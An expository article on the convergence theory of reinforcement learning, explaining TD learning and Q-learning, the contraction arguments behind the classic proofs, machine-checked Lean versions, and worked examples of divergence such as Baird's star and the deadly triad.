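# Reward and linearity assumptions in reinforcement-learning convergence theory, and what fails without them

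## Rewards, values and updates

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error how to act. The agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that rates the outcome. It then adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward it receives later. Engineers have trained game-playing systems, robot controllers and language models in this way.

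Since the late 1980s, researchers have proved that certain learning rules settle on a right answer if they run for long enough. Most of these convergence theorems assume a single fixed numerical reward, and most assume that the agent keeps its estimates in a lookup table or computes them as a weighted sum. Practical systems often violate one or both assumptions, and the consequences depend on which step of the proof relied on the violated assumption.

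### The decision problem

The theorems model the agent's world as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states s, actions a, the probability p(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward function r(s, a), and a discount factor 0 ≤ γ < 1. "Markov" means that the current state and action determine the probabilities of what comes next, regardless of what happened earlier. A single video frame of a flying ball is not a Markov state, because it doesn't show the ball's speed. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists poor state design, rules that change over time and facts hidden from the agent as ways a model can violate the assumptions.

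The reward is a scalar, meaning one number per step, as opposed to a list of numbers for several goals. A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the discounted sum of the rewards along one run:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward counts for 90 per cent as much when it arrives one step later and 81 per cent when it arrives two steps later.

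The value function V(s) is the expected return for an agent that starts in state s and follows a given policy. Its close relative Q(s, a) is the expected return for an agent that takes action a first and follows the policy afterwards. Both definitions involve an endless sum, but the sum has a repeating structure, since everything after the first reward is itself a discounted return. The Bellman equation expresses this:

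V(s) = E[r + γV(s′)]

Here E stands for the average over the policy's choice of action and the possible next states. For the best achievable behaviour the equation contains a maximum, because the best agent picks the best next action a′:

Q\*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[maxₐ′ Q\*(s′, a′)]

The smallest useful example has one state, one action and a reward of 1 at every step, with γ = 0.9. The return is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The Bellman equation V = 1 + 0.9V gives the same value without the infinite sum, since it simplifies to 0.1V = 1, so V = 10.

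### Two learning rules

An agent that knew all the probabilities could solve the Bellman equation directly. Usually it has only experience, a stream of steps in which it left state s, received reward r and arrived in s′. Temporal-difference learning, in its simplest form TD(0), corrects the estimate for s after each such step:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The arrow means "replace the left side by the right side". The step size α sets how far the estimate moves. The quantity in square brackets is the TD error, the gap between the current estimate V(s) and the target r + γV(s′). Using another of the agent's own estimates in the target is called bootstrapping. The alternative is to wait for the run to end and use the actual return. This avoids basing one estimate on another but is often much less efficient, as Murphy (2024) points out in *Reinforcement Learning*.

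In the one-state example s and s′ are the same state, and the rule becomes

V ← V + α(1 + 0.9V − V) = V + α(1 − 0.1V)

With α = 0.5 and a starting estimate of V = 0, the first update adds 0.5. The second adds 0.5 × (1 − 0.05), bringing the estimate to 0.975, and the third brings it to about 1.43. Each update removes 5 per cent of the remaining distance to 10, so the estimate is about 9.2 after 50 updates and 9.94 after 100. The correction is zero only at V = 10. It is positive below 10 and negative above it, so it always moves the estimate towards 10. This is due to the −0.1V term, which is the sum of the target's +0.9V and the estimate's −V.

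TD(0) evaluates a policy and does not improve it. Q-learning aims at the best policy directly, through estimates of Q\*:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The only new element is the maximum over next actions, which makes Q-learning off-policy. The agent can choose actions at random while it learns the value of acting optimally. TD(0) as written above is on-policy because it evaluates the same behaviour that generates the data.

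Murphy traces Q-learning through a corridor of three squares, with a reward of 1 for stepping off the far end, γ = 0.9, α = 1 and all estimates starting at zero. In the first run the agent happens to reach the end, and the estimate for the last square's forward move becomes 1. In the second run the estimate for the middle square's forward move becomes 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and in the third run the estimate for the first square's becomes 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Information about the reward moves back one square per run, and after three runs all three estimates are exact.

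### Why tables run out

A table has one entry for each state, or for each pair of state and action. That works for a corridor, but a machine with 30 on-off sensors has about a billion states, and each further sensor doubles the number. This growth is usually called the curse of dimensionality (Murphy). Large tables are hard to learn as well as to store, because an entry changes only when the agent visits that state, and the agent may never see the same state twice.

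Function approximation replaces the table with a formula that has far fewer adjustable numbers. In the linear version the designer chooses features x₁(s), x₂(s) and so on, each a number that describes the state, and the agent learns one weight for each:

V(s) ≈ w₁x₁(s) + w₂x₂(s) + …

The machine with 30 sensors could make do with 31 weights, one per sensor and a constant. TD(0) then multiplies the TD error by the features and adds the result to the weights:

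w ← w + α[r + γx(s′)·w − x(s)·w] x(s)

The dot stands for the weighted sum above. A neural network learns its own features, and its estimate is a nonlinear function of its weights.

Changing one weight alters the estimates of many states at once, including the next state, whose estimate is used to compute the target. An update meant to bring an estimate closer to its target can therefore move the target as well.

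### Three meanings of "linear"

The literature uses "linear" for three properties that have little to do with each other.

An estimate can be linear in its parameters, as in the weighted sum above, where doubling every weight doubles every estimate. The features themselves can be any function of the state, such as the square of a robot's speed. A lookup table is the special case with one feature per state, equal to 1 in that state and 0 in all others.

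The true value of a fixed policy is linear in the reward. Murphy writes the Bellman equation for all states at once as v = r + γTv, where v and r list the values and rewards and T holds the transition probabilities under the policy. The solution is v = (I − γT)⁻¹r, where I is the identity matrix, so doubling the rewards doubles the values, and adding two reward functions adds their values. Optimal values are not linear in the reward. If the one-state example has two actions, and one reward function gives 1 only for the left action and another gives 1 only for the right, the optimal value is 10 under each. Under the sum of the two reward functions, both actions give 1 and the optimal value is still 10, whereas linearity would require 20.

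The third property is linearity of the update rule. On average, TD(0) with a weighted-sum estimate has the form w ← w + α(b − Aw), which is strictly called affine because of the constant b. The rewards appear only in the vector b, while the matrix A contains the features, the discount factor and the probabilities. In the one-state example, b = 1 and A = 0.1. Q-learning has no such form, even with a table, because a maximum is not linear. If the next state's two action estimates are 4 and 0, their maximum is 4, and it is also 4 if they are 0 and 4. Averaging the two cases gives estimates of 2 and 2, whose maximum is 2, whereas a linear function would give 4.

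| Learning rule | Estimate linear in its parameters | True value sought linear in the reward | Average update linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD(0), table or weighted sum | yes | yes | yes |
| TD(0), neural network | no | yes | no |
| Q-learning, table or weighted sum | yes | no | no |

Q-learning with linear function approximation is therefore a non-linear procedure, despite its name. *Q-Learning with Stable Infinite-Dimensional Linear Function Approximation* (2026) calls direct Q-learning "more delicate" than TD learning because the target contains a maximisation and the policy behind the target changes whenever the estimates do. The theorems for tabular Q-learning rely on a property other than linearity.

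### Contraction and mean dynamics

That property is contraction, which means that the operation brings any two inputs closer together by at least a fixed factor. Repeating a contraction leads to the same fixed point from any starting guess. In the one-state example, the operation "reward plus 0.9 times the guess" turns guesses of 0 and 20 into 1 and 19, and then into 1.9 and 18.1, so the gap shrinks from 20 to 18 to 16.2. Value iteration repeatedly applies the optimal Bellman equation to all states, and Murphy states the general result that each pass multiplies the largest error in any state by at most γ. The discount factor shrinks the error, and taking the maximum over actions does not increase it.

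Updates are noisy because the agent sees only one sampled step at a time. *Understanding the theoretical properties of projected Bellman equation* (2025) gives the general form of such an update, x ← x + α(f(x) + noise), where f(x) is the average update before scaling by the step size α, and the noise averages to zero. The mean dynamics leave out the noise and follow the differential equation dx/dt = f(x), which describes a point moving smoothly with velocity f(x). According to *Deep Q-Learning with Gradient Target Tracking* (2025), the noisy rule approximates this equation in the limit when its step sizes shrink over time, and many convergence proofs in reinforcement learning rely on this.

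For the one-state example, the equation is dV/dt = 1 − 0.1V. Starting from zero, V reaches 6.32 at time 10. A hundred average updates with α = 0.1 cover the same time and reach 6.34. If each reward is instead 0 or 2 with equal probability, individual updates vary, but their average and the equation stay the same. In *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997) based their study of TD learning with weighted sums on an averaged, noise-free version of the algorithm. They stressed that this version can't be run on a large problem, because it requires all the transition probabilities, and that its purpose is to show where the real algorithm goes.

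### Four kinds of failure

When an assumption fails, learning can go wrong in four distinct ways.

Estimates can grow without limit. In the one-state example, a step size that is far too large, α = 30, takes the estimate through 0, 30, −30, 90 and −150. Shrinking the steps fixes that case, but not every case. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy constructed a problem with zero reward everywhere, so that the true value of every state is zero, and a non-linear estimate that still diverges. *Geometric Insights into the Convergence of Nonlinear TD Learning* (Brandfonbrener and Bruna, 2019) explains that this divergence is already present in the mean dynamics, where step size and noise play no part.

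Estimates can also stay bounded without converging. With α = 20, the one-state estimate alternates between 0 and 20 forever. The effect is milder with coin-toss rewards and a constant α of 0.1, where the estimate keeps fluctuating around 10 with a typical error of about 0.7. The theorems therefore require the step size to shrink, but slowly enough that the estimate can still move any distance. In *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L^2*, Liu, Xie and Zhang (2025) analysed Q-learning with a suitably randomised choice of actions. They showed that the estimates converge to the optimal values when a table is used. With a weighted sum, their theorem guarantees only that the weights approach a bounded region, and leaves open whether they converge.

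A third possibility is that estimates converge to wrong values. Suppose there are two states, one that gives a reward of 1 and one that gives 0, and each is always equally likely to come next. With γ = 0.9, their true values are 5.5 and 4.5. An agent whose only feature is a constant must give both states the same value, and TD(0) settles on 5, which is wrong for each. No single number would do better here, but in other cases the learning rule settles on an estimate much worse than the best one its features allow.

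The remaining failure is that the objective may not fit the form the algorithm assumes. Suppose a designer has two rewards, one for speed and one for safety, and wants the smaller of the two totals to be as large as possible. A run that scores (1, 0) on its first step and (0, 1) on its second has totals of 1 and 1, so the smaller total is 1. But the smaller reward on each step is 0, so the stepwise minimums add up to 0. Q-learning on the stepwise minimum would still converge to the correct values for that reward, but the designer wanted to maximize the smaller total, which is a different objective.

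A convergence theorem can rule out estimates that grow without bound, never settle, or settle on the wrong limit. It cannot show that the objective is the right one, because it takes the objective as an assumption. In *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, Zhang (2025) proved that Q-learning with a table and TD learning with a weighted sum of features converge. The proofs are written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. They assume finitely many states and actions, an agent that follows a fixed policy, and a reward function that assigns one real number to each pair of state and action. Nothing the agent learns can change that number.

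## What the standard convergence proofs show, and where each assumption is used

The convergence theory of reinforcement learning rests largely on two theorems, one about Q-learning with a table and one about TD learning with a weighted sum of features. Both proofs show that the average update moves the estimates towards a single answer, and that random noise is too weak in the long run to stop them from converging to it. The proofs use different measures of distance to that answer, which is why the theorem about features needs an assumption that the theorem about tables does not.

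### Q-learning with a table

Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the table converges to the optimal values Q\* with probability 1. They assumed finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards, and step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate. The agent must also try every action in every state infinitely often. They acknowledged that this last condition is strong, but argued that no method could be sure of finding the best policy under a weaker one.

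Watkins and Dayan prove that Q-learning converges by turning the agent's history into a card game. Each card records the state, action, reward, next state and step size from one step of experience. The cards form a stack in order of time, with the initial table at the bottom. To take action a in state s, a player searches down from the top for a card with that pair, then tosses a biased coin whose chance of heads is the card's step size. On heads, the player collects the card's reward, moves to its next state and continues with only the cards below. On tails, the player discards the card and searches further down. The Q-learning table after n steps contains exactly the optimal values of the game with n cards. As the stack grows, the game's probabilities and average rewards approach those of the real problem, and so do its optimal values.

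The game shows why the mean reward has to stay fixed. If the step size is 1/(n + 1) on the nth visit to a pair, the player is equally likely to end up with any of the past cards for that pair. The table then uses a plain average of all the rewards the pair has produced, which is the right estimate only if the mean reward has not changed between visits.

Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh (1993), in *On the Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Dynamic Programming Algorithms*, and Tsitsiklis (1994), in *Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Q-Learning*, replaced the card game with a more general argument that treats Q-learning as a contraction disturbed by noise. Let F be the operation that applies the optimal Bellman equation once to every entry of a table:

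F(Q)(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)]

Suppose no entry of a table Q₁ differs from the same entry of Q₂ by more than δ. Then the best estimate in any next state differs by at most δ between the two tables, the average over next states also differs by at most δ, and the discount factor reduces the difference to γδ:

|F(Q₁)(s, a) − F(Q₂)(s, a)| = γ |E[maxₐ′ Q₁(s′, a′) − maxₐ′ Q₂(s′, a′)]| ≤ γδ

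So F is a contraction in the maximum norm, which measures the distance between two tables by the largest gap in any entry. The reward r(s, a) is missing from the middle expression because it is the same for both tables and cancels, however large it is. If the reward depended on the table, the two rewards could differ by enough to outweigh the shrinkage due to γ.

A real update has only one sampled reward and one sampled next state to work with, so it takes the form

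Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α[F(Q)(s, a) + noise]

The noise must average zero given everything that has happened so far, which the Markov property ensures. Its variance must also be limited, but Tsitsiklis allowed it to be as large as a constant plus a multiple of the largest squared entry in the table. A random reward with finite variance meets this condition, so his proof does not require the bounded rewards that Watkins and Dayan assumed.

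Large estimates permit large noise, which could produce even larger estimates. Many proofs avoid this problem by assuming that the estimates stay bounded, but Tsitsiklis proved that they do. He divided the noise by a running scale that increases only when some estimate exceeds it by a fixed margin. The rescaled noise has bounded variance, so the shrinking steps average it out. Once the averaged noise is small enough, the contraction keeps every estimate within the margin. The scale then stops increasing, so the estimates stay bounded.

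The final step repeatedly tightens a bound on the errors. Suppose that from some time on, every entry is within D of its correct value. The average targets are then within γD of the correct values. Old estimates gradually lose their influence and the noise averages out, so every entry is eventually within slightly more than γD. With γ = 0.9, for example, the bound can shrink from D to 0.99D. Repeating the argument brings the errors down to zero. Each repetition needs the bound to shrink for all entries, so the agent must keep returning to every pair. An entry that stopped being updated would keep its error, which would affect other entries through the maximum in their targets.

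The step sizes for each pair must satisfy the Robbins–Monro conditions, which require their sum to be infinite and the sum of their squares to be finite. The infinite sum lets an estimate move any distance. In the one-state example, where the true value is 10, steps of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to only 1, and an estimate that starts at zero stalls at about 0.97. The finite sum of squares limits the total variance that noise can add. Steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on satisfy both conditions, but convergence can be extremely slow. Even without noise, the one-state estimate would need about five billion updates to come within 1 of the true value. With steps of 1/(t + 2)^0.7, which also satisfy both conditions, it needs about a thousand.

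Infinitely many visits to a state-action pair do not guarantee that its step sizes have an infinite sum if they depend on the total number of steps taken so far. With a step size of 1/t, a pair that the agent visits only at times 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on has step sizes that sum to 2. Apart from requiring an infinite sum for each pair, the theorem does not restrict how the agent explores. Tsitsiklis let the choice of action depend on past experience and did not require the agent to visit each pair with any particular frequency.

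### TD learning with features

Each entry in a table can change independently. An agent with features can represent only some functions of the state, so its updates move towards the representable function closest to the target. Replacing the target with this function is called projection, and it can increase the maximum norm. Suppose the only feature equals 1 in one state and 2 in another, and both states are equally common. If the target is (1, 1), the closest multiple of (1, 2) in the least-squares sense is (0.6, 1.2). The largest entry has grown from 1 to 1.2, and a discount factor of 0.9 reduces it only to 1.08, which is still above 1, so the argument for tables no longer applies.

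Tsitsiklis and Van Roy solved this problem by changing the measure of distance. Let d(s) be the stationary distribution, the share of time that the agent spends in state s in the long run under its fixed policy. Their norm weights each state by this share:

‖V‖² = Σ d(s) V(s)²

Now let PV be the function that assigns to each state the average of V over the possible next states. The square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, so

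(PV)(s)² ≤ Σ p(s′ | s) V(s′)²

We multiply both sides by d(s) and sum over all states s. On the right, V(s′)² then has weight equal to the share of steps that arrive in s′. In the long run the agent arrives in each state as often as it leaves, so this weight is d(s′) and the right-hand side is ‖V‖². Therefore ‖PV‖ ≤ ‖V‖, so averaging over next states does not increase a function's norm.

The weights in the norm have to be the stationary probabilities. Suppose that an agent in state 1 stays there or moves to state 2 with equal probability, and that it always returns from state 2 to state 1. It spends two-thirds of its time in state 1. The value function V = (3, 0) has expected next-state values PV = (1.5, 3). With stationary weights, the squared norm falls from 6 to 4.5. With equal weights, it rises from 4.5 to about 5.63. A discount factor of 0.9 multiplies the squared norm by 0.81, which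 reduces it to 4.56, still above 4.5. Updates that sample states from the wrong distribution lose the contraction and can diverge.

For a fixed policy, the Bellman equation turns an estimate V into r + γPV. When it is applied to two different estimates, the reward cancels, as it did for Q-learning, and the distance between them shrinks by at least the factor γ. Projecting in the same norm cannot increase this distance because, by Pythagoras' theorem, the squared norm of a function is the squared norm of its projection plus the squared norm of the remainder. Applying the Bellman equation and then projecting is therefore a contraction, so it has exactly one fixed point. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved that TD learning converges to this point with probability 1.

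### The reward appears only in the constant term

The same result follows from the average update itself, which also shows what the reward can and cannot affect. Most of the literature writes φ(s) for the features and θ for the weights, which appeared above as x(s) and w. Averaged over the stationary distribution, and before scaling by the step size, the TD(0) update is b − Aθ, where

b = ΦᵀDr and A = ΦᵀD(I − γP)Φ

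The matrix Φ has one row of features for each state, and Φᵀ is its transpose. D is the diagonal matrix of the long-run shares d(s), r lists the average reward in each state, and P contains the transition probabilities under the policy. The reward appears only in b.

The fixed point θ\* satisfies b = Aθ\*. Substituting this into the average update gives −A(θ − θ\*), so b drops out and the reward has no influence on whether the error grows or shrinks. The contraction argument shows that it shrinks. For any weights θ and the estimate V = Φθ that they produce,

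θᵀAθ = ‖V‖² − γ Σ d(s) V(s) (PV)(s) ≥ (1 − γ)‖V‖²

The inequality holds because the sum is at most ‖V‖ times ‖PV‖, and ‖PV‖ is at most ‖V‖. If the features are linearly independent, meaning none is a weighted sum of the others, any non-zero weights produce a non-zero V, so the right-hand side is positive. A matrix with this property is called positive definite. The weights then always move closer to θ\* along the mean dynamics.

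Suppose the agent in the two-state example has a single feature that equals 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 2, and receives a reward of 1 for each step from state 1. With γ = 0.9, A is about 0.37 and b about 0.67, so the weight settles at about 1.82. If the reward is 1,000 instead, b becomes 667 and the weight settles at about 1,818, but A stays the same, so the average update removes the same proportion of the error. A fixed reward can therefore change the weight's final value to any number without making a stable update unstable. A reward that depended on the weights could make the update unstable, because part of the reward would enter A.

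The reward does affect the random fluctuations around the average path. *A Diffusion Approximation for Temporal-Difference Learning with Linear Features under Markovian Noise* (Forzo, Monzio Compagnoni et al., 2026) adds a noise term to the equation dθ/dt = b − Aθ to model learning with a small, constant step size. The average squared distance from θ\* then falls exponentially to an error floor. The paper's bound on this floor is proportional to the step size and to a measure of how long successive states stay correlated. A noisier reward raises the floor but leaves the average path unchanged. The floor disappears if the step size shrinks over time.

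### Finite variance is enough

The 1997 theorem assumes that the rewards and the features have finite variance under the stationary distribution. It does not require either to be bounded, although people commonly believe it does, perhaps because many later analyses assume both are. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy explicitly allow unbounded features on an infinite set of states, and give the example of a queue in which the cost at each step is the number of customers waiting, which has no upper limit.

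With finitely many states and rewards that depend only on the transition, rewards are bounded. The distinction between bounded rewards and rewards with finite variance matters when the state set is infinite or the rewards are random. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy describe random rewards as a straightforward extension of their proof. A reward with normally distributed noise is unbounded but has finite variance, so it poses no difficulty. A reward that equals 2ᵏ with probability 2/3ᵏ, for k = 1, 2, 3, ..., has a mean of 4 but infinite variance, so the theorem does not apply to it.

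For infinite state sets, the proof also assumes that the agent's state distribution approaches the stationary one fast enough from any starting point. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy argued, without a rigorous proof, that stable queues satisfy this assumption. The assumption holds automatically when there are finitely many states, the agent can get from any state to any other, and the chain of states does not cycle with a fixed period.

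| Assumption | Role in the proof for tabular Q-learning | Role in the proof for linear TD |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed reward | The reward cancels when the proof compares two tables | The reward stays in b and out of A |
| Finite reward variance | The noise averages out | The noise averages out, and the true values have a finite norm |
| Markov data | The noise has mean zero given the past | The long-run shares d(s) exist, and correlations between steps fade |
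| Stationary sampling | None, as long as every pair keeps receiving updates | Averaging over next states does not enlarge a function |
| Independent features | Automatic, since each entry has its own weight | Only one set of weights solves Aθ = b |
| Linear estimate | A table is a special case in which each entry changes alone | Projection does not enlarge a function, and A does not change as the agent learns |
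| Shrinking steps | Noise dies out, while the infinite sum lets estimates travel any distance | The same |

The stationary-sampling assumption includes a fixed policy, because d(s) depends on the policy. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy noted that their analysis does not cover an agent that keeps changing its behaviour to match its latest estimates. If the behaviour eventually stops changing, the theorem applies from then on.

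### How far the answer can be from the truth

TD learning converges to the fixed point of the projected Bellman equation, which is usually not the best approximation that the features allow. The best approximation is the projection of the true value function V, written ΠV. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy bounded the difference for a whole family of algorithms called TD(λ). The number λ lies between 0 and 1 and determines how far the target looks ahead before it relies on an estimate: TD(0) uses one reward and the next estimate, and TD(1) uses the actual return. Their bound is

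‖Φθ\* − V‖ ≤ (1 − λγ)/(1 − γ) × ‖ΠV − V‖

For λ = 0 the factor is 1/(1 − γ). The distance from Φθ\* to V is at most the distance from Φθ\* to ΠV plus the distance from ΠV to V. By the contraction, the first of these is at most γ‖Φθ\* − V‖, and solving for ‖Φθ\* − V‖ gives the factor.

A footnote in the paper credits V. Papavassiliou with a better factor:

(1 − λγ)/√((1 − γ)(1 + γ − 2λγ))

For λ = 0 this equals 1/√(1 − γ²). The improvement comes from the right angle between the leftover part V − ΠV and everything the features can represent, which makes it possible to add squared distances instead of distances. With a discount factor of 0.99, the two factors are:

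| λ | Factor in the theorem | Factor in the footnote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 7.1 |
| 0.5 | 50.5 | 5.05 |
| 0.9 | 10.9 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

With γ = 0.99, the theorem's bound means that TD(0)'s error could be up to 100 times that of the best approximation, but the same paper tightens the bound to about 7 times. The actual ratio can be smaller than either bound. In the two-state example with γ = 0.9, the true values are about 6.9 and 6.2. The single feature forces the estimate for state 2 to be zero, so even the best approximation has an error of about 3.6. TD(0) also underestimates state 1, because its targets use a value of zero for state 2, and its error is about 5.5. This is about 1.5 times the best approximation's error, compared with bounds of 10 and 2.3 for this γ.

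If the features can represent the true values exactly, the right-hand side of the bound is zero. *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, a shorter companion paper by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, points out that TD learning then finds the true values for every λ. In all other cases the bound is tighter for larger λ, but Tsitsiklis and Van Roy cite experiments in which smaller values led to much faster learning.

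### Assumptions that proved dispensable

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy assumed, for convenience, that the chain of states does not cycle with a fixed period and that the features are linearly independent. The second assumption is a convenience because one can remove any feature that is a weighted sum of the others, but in practice designers often cannot tell which features to remove. Wang and Zhang (2024), in *Almost Sure Convergence of Linear Temporal Difference Learning with Arbitrary Features*, point to features that come from a neural network and to agents that meet new observations one after another, where nobody can check for independence in advance.

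If the one-state agent has two identical features, both equal to 1, its estimate is θ₁ + θ₂. Each update of the unmodified algorithm changes both weights by the same amount, so their difference stays constant. Starting from (4, 0), the weights approach (7, 3), and starting from (0, 0), they approach (5, 5). Both limits give the correct value of 10. The matrix A is no longer positive definite, because moving the weights along the direction (1, −1) changes neither the estimate nor the update.

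Wang and Zhang proved the general version of this. The equation Aθ = b always has at least one solution, and all its solutions give the same value estimates, except possibly at states the agent visits with probability zero. The weights approach the set of solutions with probability 1. The proof does not show that they converge to a single solution, but this doesn't matter if the agent needs only the values. The result assumes bounded rewards and features, so it doesn't fully replace the 1997 theorem.

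*Finite Sample Analysis of Linear Temporal Difference Learning with Arbitrary Features* (Xie, Chandra and colleagues, 2025) added a rate of convergence. Of the ten earlier analyses it compares, nine assume independent features, and the tenth, by Wang and Zhang, gives no rate. Xie and colleagues measured the distance from the weights to the nearest solution, instead of to one chosen solution. For step sizes proportional to 1/t with a large enough constant, the expected square of this distance falls roughly as (ln t)/t. They proved a similar result for TD learning that evaluates a fixed policy by its average reward per step, without discounting.

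Later work on convergence rates introduced another assumption that turned out to be unnecessary. To keep the estimates from growing, several analyses added a step to the algorithm that moves the weights back into a fixed bounded region whenever they leave it. This step is also called projection, but it is unrelated to the projection onto the features, and the 1997 theorem does not use it. According to *A Robust Õ(1/√T) Rate for Unprojected TD Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Lee and Orabona, 2025), practitioners do not use it either.

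There are two kinds of convergence rate, fast and robust. Under the fast rate, the error after T updates falls roughly as 1/T, but the constant grows with the inverse square of a curvature parameter that can be very small, for example when two features are almost identical. Under the robust rate, the error falls only as 1/√T, but the constant does not depend on the curvature. If the curvature is 0.01 and all other constants are 1, the fast rate gives the smaller error only after 100 million updates. Srikant and Ying removed the bounded region from the analysis of the fast rate in 2019, and Lee and Orabona removed it from the analysis of the robust rate.

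Lee and Orabona used a step size slightly smaller than 1/√t, reduced by a factor that grows with the logarithms of t and T. They showed by induction that if the weights have stayed within a certain distance of the solution on average, the next update keeps them there. Their guarantee applies to a weighted average of the weights over the run. It assumes bounded rewards and independent features of bounded size.

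### The machine-checked proofs

Proofs in this area are long and easy to get wrong. Zhang cites a peer-reviewed 2012 paper whose erratum indicates that one of its main results was wrong, and a standard textbook whose second edition fixes a major gap in the first. Such cases motivated him to write the Lean proofs of convergence for tabular Q-learning and linear TD. In the *Reinforcement Learning Journal* (2026), he describes them as an important step towards formalising the field's convergence results. He had no experience with Lean when he started, and finished in three months of part-time work with help from Gemini and ChatGPT.

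The formal theorems are narrower than the originals. They require finitely many states, a fixed policy, an irreducible and aperiodic Markov chain and, for TD, linearly independent features. When the data come from a single continuous run, the step size must be 1/(t + 2)^ν with ν between 2/3 and 1, a restriction that comes from the proof method rather than the algorithms. The theorems also assume noiseless rewards, and for TD Zhang used the average reward in each state. The Lean proofs therefore confirm the contraction arguments but do not cover the unbounded reward noise that Tsitsiklis and Van Roy allowed.

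Zhang also avoided the usual proof through the mean dynamics, because Lean's mathematical library contains few results about differential equations. He used a special case of the Robbins–Siegmund theorem instead. Suppose a non-negative error measure has an expected next value of at most (1 − α) times its current value, plus a constant times α². If the step sizes α satisfy the Robbins–Monro conditions, the error goes to zero with probability 1. For linear TD, the squared distance from the weights to θ\* is such a measure, because A is positive definite.

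The maximum norm is the natural measure for Q-learning, but the argument needs a smooth function, and this norm has corners where the largest entry changes. Zhang replaced it with the p-norm, the pth root of the sum of the pth powers of the entries' absolute values, which approaches the maximum norm as p grows. The contraction holds only if p is large enough. For 100 state-action pairs that the agent visits equally often, with γ = 0.9, his condition requires p to exceed about 4,600. This doesn't affect the algorithm, since p appears only in the proof.

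Zhang also had to handle correlations between successive steps, and did so by dividing the run into longer and longer blocks, so that within each block the chain's state has time to become nearly independent of where it started. A human reader would immediately accept the formula for the average update at a later step given the present state, but it took about 1,000 lines of Lean, a tenth of the whole project.

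The formal proofs do not yet cover Q-learning with a policy that changes with the estimates, or methods that adjust the policy directly. In those cases the learner's current estimates determine which states it sees next, and Zhang expects the framework will need major changes to handle them.

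## Linear value learning that diverges or settles on a wrong answer

The convergence proof for TD learning with features requires the agent to update each state as often as its own policy visits it. If the agent updates states in other proportions, its value estimate can diverge even when the reward is fixed and the estimate is linear, and this can happen with only two states and one weight.

### Two states and one weight

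In this example, both states always lead to state 2. All rewards are zero, so both true values are zero. The only feature is 1 in state 1 and 2 in state 2, so the value estimates are θ and 2θ. Setting θ = 0 makes both estimates exact.

Before scaling by the step size, the TD(0) updates change θ by

- in state 1: (γ · 2θ − θ) × 1 = (2γ − 1)θ
- in state 2: (γ · 2θ − 2θ) × 2 = (4γ − 4)θ

If the agent updates both states equally often, each pair of updates changes θ in proportion to their sum, (6γ − 5)θ. When γ exceeds 5/6, this sum has the same sign as θ, so θ moves away from zero. With γ = 0.9, the average change per update is 0.2θ. A step size of 0.1 then multiplies θ by about 1.02 per update, so a θ that starts at 1 reaches about 7 after 100 updates and about 400 million after 1,000. If the step sizes shrink but their sum is infinite, θ still grows without bound, only more slowly.

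The growth comes from state 1. When θ is positive, the target for state 1, 1.8θ, is above the estimate, θ, so the update raises θ. This raises the target 1.8 times as much as the estimate, so the gap widens. An update in state 2 lowers θ by 0.4θ, half of the 0.8θ that an update in state 1 adds.

An agent that follows the chain leaves state 1 at most once and spends the rest of its time in state 2, where every update shrinks θ. With γ = 0.9, θ diverges only if more than a third of the updates take place in state 1.

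The reward does not affect this, since it changes only b in the average update b − Aθ, and A is −0.2 here. For example, with a reward of 1 at every step, both true values are 10 and the average update is 1.5 + 0.2θ. This is zero only at θ = −7.5, where the estimates are −7.5 and −15, and TD(0) still moves away from that point.

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved more generally that for any update frequencies chosen in advance and any discount factor between 5/6 and 1, there is a Markov chain with zero rewards and a single feature on which TD(0) diverges. The expected distance between the weight and its correct value grows without limit. The theorem shows that no fixed choice of frequencies prevents divergence on every chain, not that off-policy frequencies always fail.

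### Baird's star and the deadly triad

Leemon Baird's 1995 star example also diverges, with seven weights for six states, so the divergence does not depend on having a single weight for two states. Each of the five outer states has the estimate w₀ + 2wᵢ, with its own wᵢ, and the central state has the estimate 2w₀ + w₆. Every transition leads to the centre and every reward is zero. The weights can represent any values for the six states, including the true ones.

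Even if the agent updates all six states equally often, the weights diverge when γ exceeds 14/15. With γ = 0.99 and a step size of 0.01, they oscillate, and the swings grow about 70-fold per 1,000 sweeps through the states. The shared weight w₀ causes this divergence. When the centre's estimate is well above the others, all five outer updates raise w₀ and only the centre's update lowers it. Each increase in w₀ raises the centre's estimate twice as much as it raises the others.

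*A Unifying View of Linear Function Approximation in Off-Policy RL* (Wu, Greenwald and Parr, 2025) shows that TD learning converges if the feature vectors of different states are orthogonal. Updating one state's estimate then leaves the others unchanged, as when each state's value is stored separately in a table.

In their 2018 textbook, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto called the combination of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data the "deadly triad". Removing any one of them stabilises the two-state example. If each state's value is stored separately in a table, the entry for state 2 shrinks to zero and the entry for state 1 follows. Without bootstrapping, the targets are the actual returns, which are zero, so the two changes become −θ and −4θ, and both shrink θ. With on-policy data, the agent stays in state 2, where updates also shrink θ. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy showed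 more generally that, with suitable step sizes, the averaged form of TD(1), which doesn't bootstrap, finds the best approximation for whatever state frequencies the agent uses.

The triad makes divergence possible but not certain. With γ = 0.8, the two-state example still combines all three elements, yet θ converges to zero. Wu and colleagues therefore looked for the exact conditions that determine whether learning diverges, and found that these depend on the features, sampling frequencies and transition probabilities together.

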